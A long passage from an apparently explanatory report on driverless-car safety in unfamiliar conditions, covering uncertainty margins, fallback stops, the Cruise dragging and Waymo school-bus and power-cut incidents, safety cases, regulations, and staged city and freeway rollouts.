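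The method works with any predictor, since a poor one gets a wider margin. But it assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change how probable they are. New conditions break this assumption. Suppose rain makes every forecast error 50% larger. The 1.2-metre circle now covers only the errors that would have been under 0.8 metres in dry weather. If 70% of dry-weather errors were that small, the circle covers 70% of errors in the rain, though the software still reports 90%.

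Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across all cases. If a tenth of the cases are foggy, the margin could cover 95% of errors in clear air and only 45% in fog and still meet its target. Engineers also need about a million past errors to limit failures to one forecast in a million.

Robust conformal prediction adds an allowance for changed conditions:

robust margin = C + Δ(r)

Here C is the ordinary margin, and Δ(r) is the extra width needed if the new errors differ from the old ones by at most r. Choosing r is difficult because the guarantee fails if r is too small, and the circles may fill the road if it is too large.

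Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the allowance small by measuring a feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for each value of that feature. The car measures the current value, calculates C from the synthetic errors generated for that value, and adds Δ(r) to cover the model's inaccuracy.

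The test used a simple simulator with one controlled car and two other moving vehicles in a two-lane corridor, and measured how fast the other vehicles moved sideways. The generative model trained on five of the ten sets of changed conditions. When the car planned its whole route at the start, margins from the original conditions led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic errors without the extra allowance led to some. Both versions with the allowance met the 90% coverage target in all ten sets and had almost no safety violations.

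When the car replanned at every step, it had fewer collisions even where its margins were too narrow, because it could correct its path as other road users moved. This suggests that frequent replanning helps protect the car even when the statistics are wrong.

These results don't show that a car could handle its first snowfall. Four of the five unseen sets of conditions lay between sets used in training, so the model mostly had to interpolate. It can't handle a police officer or a flood by interpolating between measured traffic densities. The computation also took up to half a second per step, and a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres in that time. The guarantee holds only if the planner finds a path that avoids every margin, so the car needs a fallback for when no such path exists.

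### Where it is dangerous to stop

A car that is unsure usually falls back to a "minimal risk condition", meaning the lowest risk it can reach in the circumstances, which may still be high. It could stop in its lane, pull over to the side or drive on to a parking space. Stopping in the lane is the simplest option, but it can be the most dangerous for other road users.

Stopping on a quiet 20 mph street would merely annoy people, but the same stop can be dangerous in a 60 mph lane just beyond a bend. Suppose drivers behind can't see the stationary car until they are 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 90 metres to stop, and so would hit the car at about 47 mph. A level crossing, a fire station entrance and a road with rising water are also bad places to stop.

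Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car has to locate itself and detect what is around it, including anything in its path. If it is pulling over because its perception has failed, it may not be able to do this.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the car moved to the right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and caused severe injuries (Fortune, 2024), but she survived.

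The car pulled over because its software had classified the crash as a side impact. Clearing the lane is normally sensible after a minor scrape. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software had failed to detect the woman's location and had misjudged both the car's own position and which part of the car had hit her. These mistakes led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

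*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the robotaxi's software lost track of the woman after the first car hit her. While the robotaxi was dragging her, one of its cameras had a partial view of her legs, but the software did not detect her.

A novelty detector might have flagged such an unusual scene, but the software had already assigned the crash to a familiar category with its own programmed response. It would be safer for the car to stay still after any collision that might involve a person, however the software classified it, until someone had checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Staying still would usually block a lane for a few minutes, and it would be wrong if, for example, the car were on fire.

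Cruise recalled 950 of its systems to change how they respond after a crash, according to NHTSA. Cruise said of the first impact that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, but the 2024 analysis argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waiting for remote confirmation works only if the remote human gives the right answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which the car detected its uncertainty and stopped, but the remote human gave it the wrong answer.

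At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

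Waymo had recalled its software over similar violations a month earlier. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates what the investigators found. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and investigators had not yet determined a probable cause. The account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer or what the agent could see.

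How the software uses the answer also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the car's software put the chance of active signals at 95%, and that agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time, independently of the software. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 19 to 1. A "no" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, reducing them to about 0.39 to 1, or a 28% chance that children are boarding. A car that treated the answer as an instruction would go despite that risk, when treating it as evidence would have led it to keep waiting or ask someone else.

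Humans drove the other five vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations recorded in the Austin school district. But the Waymo had already done the right thing before it asked for help. Remote agents can be tired, distracted or in a hurry, so remote assistance brings back the human lapses that driverless cars are supposed to eliminate. The car also asks for help mainly in unfamiliar situations, where it is least able to correct an agent's mistake.

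### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance and wait for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

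Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise far above their usual number, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

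The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they were recorded as unable to proceed without outside help. One car could make several of these stops, although SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself and that some were due to ordinary congestion. In the other cases, the company's staff or emergency workers had to move the car manually.

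The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), describes some of the consequences of these stops, which their number alone doesn't show. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo to make room for more crews, and a third Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

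Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### When the whole fleet needs help at once

Whether a fallback is adequate depends on how many cars need it at once, as well as how often each car needs it. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If these failures are independent, about 8 cars are stuck in an average hour, and more than 20 are stuck in only about one hour in 10,000. A small recovery team could cope. Now suppose that a single cause strands all 800 cars in one hour out of every 100, and that none get stuck otherwise. The average is still 8 cars an hour, but the same team would be overwhelmed when all 800 got stuck.

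Remote assistance has the same weakness. Suppose each of the 800 cars asks one question every four hours, and ten agents take a minute to answer each question. The cars ask 200 questions an hour, and the agents can answer 600, so waits are short. Now suppose a power cut gives each car a question after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 600 an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 80 minutes on average and spends 70 of those minutes waiting.

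These figures are invented, but they show how a system that has worked well for years can fail within an hour. The San Francisco power cut also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun returning cars to its depots at about 3 pm. The surge in the cars' requests also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, according to the company's explanation to city supervisors, as SFCTA reported. The calculation at the start multiplied the success rates of detection, response and help, so it is too optimistic for an event that can make several of them fail together.

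Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote agents handle each car separately.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo told the utilities commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking. It said that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly, and that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and send fewer requests.

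At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars in a regional outage now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also apologised at the hearing and said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

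These changes should prevent much of the backlog in another power cut. They also remove a human check in a situation where Waymo once thought it worthwhile. That is reasonable if the cars were nearly always right and the agents only confirmed it. Waymo could show this by publishing how often the agents said no.

The blackout setting won't help when something else makes many cars unsure at once. An earthquake could lead cars to send requests for help with rubble, broken roads and people walking in the street, and could also cut the mobile network that carries those requests. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic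 failures.

Another shared cause affected the fleet on 4 July 2026, when Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The mayor then asked the state for tougher standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

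The city wants operators to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with its emergency services. A useful exercise would have hundreds of cars ask for help within the same few minutes and measure how long they wait. Outsiders can't estimate that wait because Waymo declined, at the March hearing, to say how many remote staff it has for each car.

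## Judging the safety case

Before a company opens a service in a new place, someone has to decide whether its evidence of safety is good enough. The company usually presents this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case should cover how many remote staff there are per car and how far away the sensors can detect a pedestrian in snow, among other things. It should also explain why evidence from familiar conditions applies to unfamiliar ones.

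### A short case for a snowy city

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians in snow". Evidence includes crash records, test results and design documents. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim.

Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers also set requirements for each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, by working out what harm its mistakes could cause.

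Suppose a fleet with a good record in dry cities wants to carry passengers through the winter in a snowy one, at up to 25 mph. Its main claim is that the service will pose no unreasonable risk. A short case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| On dry days, the cars drive as safely as in the old cities | 50 million miles of crash records; a comparison of the streets | The cities are alike in the ways that affect crashes |
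| In snow, the cars stop in time for pedestrians | Detection at 40 metres in heavy snow; stopping within 31 metres on packed snow | The cars detect people before they need to brake (**could fail here**) |
| The cars leave the road before the snow gets too heavy | Drills in which every car reached a depot within 40 minutes | Weather alerts come at least 40 minutes ahead |
| A car that can't continue stops safely | Tests of emergency stops on snowy streets | The test streets include the worst places to stop |

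The argument in the second row fails because it assumes that streets have as much grip as the test track. The test results are correct, and they show that the car detects a pedestrian at 40 metres and needs 31 to stop on packed snow. But a winter city also has ice. If the car can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared on ice, compared with 2.5 on packed snow, it needs about 47 metres to stop from 25 mph, and it would hit a pedestrian it detected at 40. The company could repair the argument by slowing the cars to 22 mph on ice, but it would then need evidence that they can detect when they are on ice.

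The assumption about weather alerts could hold for years and then fail, as it did in Atlanta, where roads flooded before any alert. Hodge and colleagues therefore say the system should keep checking on the road whether it meets its requirements, and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without an equipment fault, developers should reduce the risk from the hazardous scenarios they know about and shrink the set they don't. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats these as two separate arguments. For known hazards, it recommends estimating the risk, setting a target and reducing the risk until it meets the target. For unknown hazards, the company needs enough confidence that the remaining risk won't exceed any of its limits.

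The standard's rule for when to stop test driving is the same 3/n bound at 95% confidence, so a limit of one hazardous event per million miles requires 3 million miles without one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the calculation is valid only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, known and unknown. For example, 3 million miles in Phoenix would not show whether the cars are safe in snow.

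UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, focuses on whether a safety case is complete. It lists topics that a company must cover in its safety case or give a reason for leaving out, and it requires the company to monitor whether its assumptions still hold after release. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a driving test. A company can therefore meet the requirement to address snow with a weak argument, which makes the choice of reviewer important.

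ISO 34502 (2022) compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. Testers build foreseeable scenarios and check whether the system avoids the collisions that such a driver would avoid. This comparison is harder to define in severe weather, because a careful driver might stay home in a snowstorm. The test is easier for the system to pass if it assumes that the driver is already on the road.

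### What regulators require

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides whether to bring it into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement.

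A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Their central principle is that automated driving should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation has no numerical thresholds. The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of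 the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

The draft requires the manufacturer to define the operational design domain, including road types, weather and lighting, and to show that it has validated the system for that domain. A manufacturer that added snow to the domain would have to add evidence about snow. The approving authority would still have to decide whether evidence from light snow was enough for a domain described as "winter weather".

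Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* claims that No. 185 makes manufacturers prove how much of the domain their scenarios cover, and that miles driven don't count as evidence. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, and its claim about miles looks too strong, since Sidley lists real-world testing among the kinds of validation in the global draft. But a mileage total alone would not show that a car had met every condition in its domain.

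The United States has no federal rule that requires a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against existing standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if problems appear. A company therefore doesn't need NHTSA to approve its winter driving in advance, though it may need a state's permission. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations, but expects the text to influence what evidence regulators find credible. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. In October NHTSA sent a UN meeting an outline with potential chapters on safety cases, work zones and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

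Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval before a car may drive itself. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself, so a car authorised only for dry roads would need a new authorisation for snow. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, had proposed approving the vehicle separately from its deployment in a particular environment, so an assessor would have to consider each new city.

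### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo has published more about its method than about its results. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out 12 criteria that the company uses to approve a new version of its system.

Six of the criteria mainly concern how the car drives:

- its predicted collision rate compared with the human benchmark
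- its ability to avoid collisions that others cause, compared with a model such as Waymo's attentive driver
- its compliance with traffic rules
- its behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- its performance in situations that could cause severe injury
- how often it stops, slows or gets stranded without good reason

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checking that the system meets its requirements, investigating bugs, managing the remaining risks, and monitoring the cars in service.

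The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior managers, who make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with limits. It can leave out a condition such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the system is approved for the same range of rainfall but the actual rainfall differs. These limits reduce the harm if Waymo has overestimated how well the car drives, though they don't make it better at driving in rain.

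The criterion on severe injuries is particularly relevant to unfamiliar conditions. Waymo tests the situations it can foresee and also considers how often its staff discover new ones. This loosely resembles the Good–Turing estimate. Outsiders could learn a good deal about how prepared the cars were from a discovery rate for each city and season.

No criterion has formal priority. The board weighs them together, which Favarò and colleagues call a qualitative aggregation, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. The board has to use some judgement because the kinds of evidence differ so much. But good results elsewhere could outweigh a poor result in one condition, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that had happened.

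Waymo's safety case is a separate document, written by a team independent of the staff who run the company's safety methods. The team argues that these methods will reliably keep risk at an acceptable level from one release to the next, and another internal reviewer then checks the document for bias. Much of the case is therefore about whether Waymo makes its decisions well. The evidence about a particular release in a particular city is in the readiness review.

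### What the auditors examined

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors read policies on how staff write claims, choose evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to check that the company applied these policies consistently. They found that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and working practices and spent several days on site.

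An audit like this can show that a company has a sound procedure and follows it, but not that the procedure gave the right answer about snow. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention the auditors repeating a driving test or checking a predicted crash rate. Within three months of the announcement, the San Francisco power cut had overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance, and a remote agent had given a car the wrong answer about a school bus. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its programme for emergency services, a year before the power cut left emergency dispatchers waiting on the company's hotline.

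Waymo has not published its safety case. According to The Verge Today, a Waymo spokesperson said in 2023 that companies typically share such documents with regulators because they often contain sensitive business information. Favarò and colleagues leave out the company's numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of what to measure. Readers can learn that Waymo decides separately whether its cars can drive in denser fog, but not how well a car has to drive in fog before the board approves it. Waymo could publish those targets, and whether each release met them, without revealing how its software works.

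### Five arguments that a good record will carry over

Companies can use several arguments to extend a safety case to conditions in which their cars have little or no record.

The most natural argument is that the new conditions resemble the old ones. Waymo's injury-crash rates differ fairly little between its five cities, which is good evidence that its cars drive about equally well across American cities with little snow. To extend the argument to a snowy city, a company would have to name the features that make two places alike and show that those features predict crashes. Jang's similarity measure has not yet passed that kind of check. Similarity is therefore a reasonable argument for expanding to another city in the Arizona desert, but a poor one for driving through a first snowy winter.

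A company can also argue that its tests cover the scenarios that matter, but 100% coverage means only that the cars have faced every scenario on the company's list. To check the list, the company could send cars to the new city with specialists at the wheel and count the hazards that aren't on it. If they find new kinds of hazard ten times as often in a month of snow as in a month in the old cities, the list isn't complete enough to rely on there.

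The margin over human drivers seems to leave room for error. Waymo's cars could have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile and still match the human benchmark of 3.77. But this margin varies a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Increase that would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 times |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 8.0 times |
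| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.3 times |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 times |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 times |

A new city might be more like Los Angeles than San Francisco in this respect. More important, nothing limits how much worse a car can get. The invented perception system in the first section failed 100 times as often in fog as in clear air, which is more than any margin in the table would cover. A wide margin helps with a modest loss of skill, such as slightly worse predictions of what pedestrians will do, but it gives little protection if the car can't detect ice at all.

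Companies also argue that a car that meets something it can't handle will stop safely as a fallback. They then have to show that the stop itself is safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a case from March 2026 in which a Waymo blocked emergency medics responding to a mass shooting in Austin. In a snowy city, snowbanks may fill the places where a car would pull over, and the storm that stops the cars also slows the crews who recover them. The company would need to test the fallback in snow, with many cars stopping at once.

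Past success in new places is the simplest argument that self-driving cars will stay safer in unfamiliar conditions, and probably the most persuasive to the public. After Phoenix, Waymo expanded to four other areas included in its crash record, and its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all four. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each move had a 53% chance of failure, there would still be a 5% chance that all four would succeed (0.47⁴). Waymo also chose the cities and when to enter them, and none of the four has long, snowy winters.

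In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman uses the violations in Austin to question what past miles can prove. If Waymo's cars had been passing stopped buses illegally for years, the company had either missed the problem or failed to fix it. If the behaviour was new, good driving by earlier software had not predicted it. In either case, he asks what other serious hazards might appear as the service spreads to more cities.

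These arguments best support a small, closely watched start. If the streets are similar and the safety margin is wide, a regulator might reasonably let 20 cars drive in light snow. It should ask for results from heavy snow before allowing 2,000 cars to drive in it.

### Whether a good average is enough

Even a complete record of miles driven in snow wouldn't settle every disagreement about safety. Koopman objects more broadly that a good average can hide harm to a particular group, or driving that no one would excuse in a human.

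Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. A driverless fleet that replaced them might injure 10 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 60%, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to ride, would rise by 50%. Waymo's record shows less danger to pedestrians as a whole, but the published figures don't separate out children or wheelchair users, so the cars could still be more dangerous than human drivers for one of those groups.

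The other part of the objection is that some duties apply every time. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by pointing to ten years without a crash. Koopman writes that a person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators took no visible action against Waymo. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused.

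One reader replied to his post that driverless cars may be worth accepting if they are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. Developers make a similar argument, that delay also causes deaths. This argument is strong in Waymo's existing cities. The company's cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, so every 5 million miles they drive in place of people would prevent about one serious crash. In Austin, if stopping service during bus hours had moved 500,000 miles of travel to human drivers, the published rates imply about 1.4 more injury crashes.

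The same reply is much weaker for a new condition, because it assumes that the cars are safer there, which is what the tests are meant to establish. Waiting can also do little harm. Waymo's 60 cars in Denver might drive 270,000 snowy miles in a winter. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance. So even if the driverless cars would have had none, keeping specialists at the wheel for another winter would add at most about one injury crash. A bigger fleet would increase the harm from delay, but also the harm if the cars drove badly.

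Koopman suggests that Waymo could have kept its Austin service running without accepting the violations, by putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep them away from buses.

Waymo's published position is closer to Koopman's than this dispute suggests. Favarò and colleagues say there is no need to choose between average outcomes and correct behaviour in single events, and their criteria include both. They don't say which should take priority when the two conflict, as happened in Austin.

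Some of this disagreement is about facts. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo has said that its cars do better than people. Someone could settle this by counting how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers each met, and how many they passed illegally. Data can also show whether a repair works and whether riders would otherwise have driven themselves.

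Data alone cannot settle whether fewer injuries overall would justify a higher risk to children, or how long a company may keep operating with a dangerous fault it knows about. Current rules give little guidance on these questions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined the EU's regulation on automated driving and an earlier UN one, and found that both use human driving as the baseline but don't make clear how to treat anything beyond net accident statistics. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that regulation must define acceptable risk by more than a death rate, and that the public should help decide it.

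Koopman proposes something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence. After repeated dangerous violations, a company would have to stop operating or remove the situation in which they happened from its cars' operational design domain. Regulators would still have to choose how many points each violation carries, but they could do so before the next dispute, when no particular company's service depends on the answer.

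## Releasing the car into new cities and onto new roads

Koopman's penalty points would take effect only after a company's cars had repeatedly broken the rules. Releasing cars in stages limits harm earlier, because a fault does less damage in 20 cars than in 2,000. But someone has to decide in advance what evidence is needed to start each stage and what events would reverse it. Waymo's move into new cities has gone well by the published crash figures. Its move onto freeways went through similar stages, but in November 2026 California banned its driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

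### From mapping to a full service

When a company enters a new place, people first drive the streets to record them for the map. The software then drives with a specialist at the wheel, and later with nobody at the wheel and only employees as passengers. The company then opens the service to a limited number of public riders, and eventually to everyone.

Waymo moved onto freeways in stages. It began intensive freeway tests in 2023 and carried its own employees first, according to Ta Nea's *ΗΠΑ* (2025), a Greek news report. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the cars used freeways only with a safety driver until 2024, when driverless trips began in Phoenix. On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco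 Bay Area* reported that riders had to choose the option in the app, and that only some of them could at first.

Each stage exposes more people to the car's mistakes, so each should require stronger evidence than the one before. A reasonable set of requirements might be:

| Stage | Evidence that should open it |
|---|---|
| Supervised driving | A map that matches the streets; a list of local features the cars have not met elsewhere |
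| Driverless rides for employees | Few new kinds of hazard still turning up; simulations of what the car would have done each time a specialist took over |
| Limited public service | Tests of the fallback on local streets; no dangerous violations in a fixed number of encounters with each listed hazard |
| Wider service | Injury crashes and dangerous violations below limits chosen in advance, including at night and in local bad weather |

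Crash counts are little help early in a release. Suppose 50 cars each drive 150 miles a day in a new city for 100 days, a total of 750,000 miles. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would average 0.5 injury crashes over that period. If their crash rate doubled there, they would average 1.0 and still have a 37% chance of none. Three months without an injury crash would therefore be strong evidence against a tenfold increase, but not against a doubling.

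The early stages can also miss conditions that matter later. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, for example, so employees who ride mainly in the daytime would seldom encounter one of these closures.

### Results from Phoenix to Atlanta

Opening a service in a new city tests whether the car's skill transfers there. These are the differences from human drivers that Waymo and IIHS found in each city:

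| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes (Waymo) | Airbag crashes (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | −71% | −77% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | −90% | −84% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | −65% | −77% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | −84% | −90% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | −87% | −92% | not included |

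The two sources roughly agree about Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, much of the disagreement arises because IIHS compares Waymo with drivers across a much wider area. In Austin, the main problem is too little data.

Waymo began a limited service in Austin in 2024, and the IIHS count stops at the end of that year. IIHS notes that its Austin sample was relatively small. In a small sample, one crash can change the result a lot. For instance, if Waymo's cars had 2 crashes where human drivers would have had 1.92, Waymo's crash rate would be 4% higher, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 87% lower to 276% higher.

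The two studies also count different things. A police-reportable crash may involve only property damage, so self-driving cars could have more of these crashes than human drivers and still injure fewer people.

Waymo's later figures for Austin cover far more driving. They imply about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 at the human benchmark rate. That benchmark would have to be more than six times the true human rate to explain the whole difference. The two benchmarks for injury crashes differ most in San Francisco, by a factor of 5.3. The later figures are therefore much better evidence about Austin than the 4% figure.

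The cars' own crash rates are a better measure of how well safety carries over between cities than the percentages, which also depend on how people drive in each city. If Waymo's true injury-crash rate were the same everywhere, its cars would have had about 62 injury crashes in Phoenix and 45 in Los Angeles. They had about 52 and 58. Across the five cities, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five, so the record gives no clear sign that the cars drive worse in any of these cities than in the others.

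Waymo says that results like these build confidence that its approval process will work similarly well in new areas. That is reasonable for places that pose the same problems, but the record covers only surface streets and includes no appreciable snow.

It also covers fewer than half of the places where Waymo operates. The company had 13 operating areas by November, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), and it publishes comparisons only for cities where its cars have driven enough miles. Some published results are weak evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance and would have had a 15% chance of having none.

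Good city averages can also hide specific failures. Austin and Atlanta have the largest reductions in airbag crashes, but they are where Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and where one drove into a flooded street.

### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo knew before it opened freeway rides that roadworks would be a problem. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann listed construction and police activity among the hazards that can be different on freeways. He said Waymo had studied these cases deeply and "made sure" its system could handle them all. In the same article, Koopman warned that miles at low speeds "don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds".

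His warning has a physical basis. A car at 65 mph, roughly Waymo's freeway limit, has almost seven times the energy of one at 25 mph. Slowing sharply or stopping when unsure is also much more dangerous in fast traffic, so the software has to balance the danger of a possible lane closure against the risk that braking will cause a crash with nearby cars.

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, as amended on 2 July, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on a freeway on 11 April 2026. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six entries the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. In May, Waymo extended freeway rides to Miami.

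On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The report attributes this to wrong priorities among hazards, poor recognition of the construction zone, or both, but it doesn't identify which hazards the software prioritized.

Elliot Slade, a passenger on a Bay Area freeway that month, said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that his car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

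The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. Waymo told the public it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software", as quoted in SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). On 1 June, the company's Safety Board asked for more information, and a week later it decided on a recall. Recall 26E035 covered the 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway travel.

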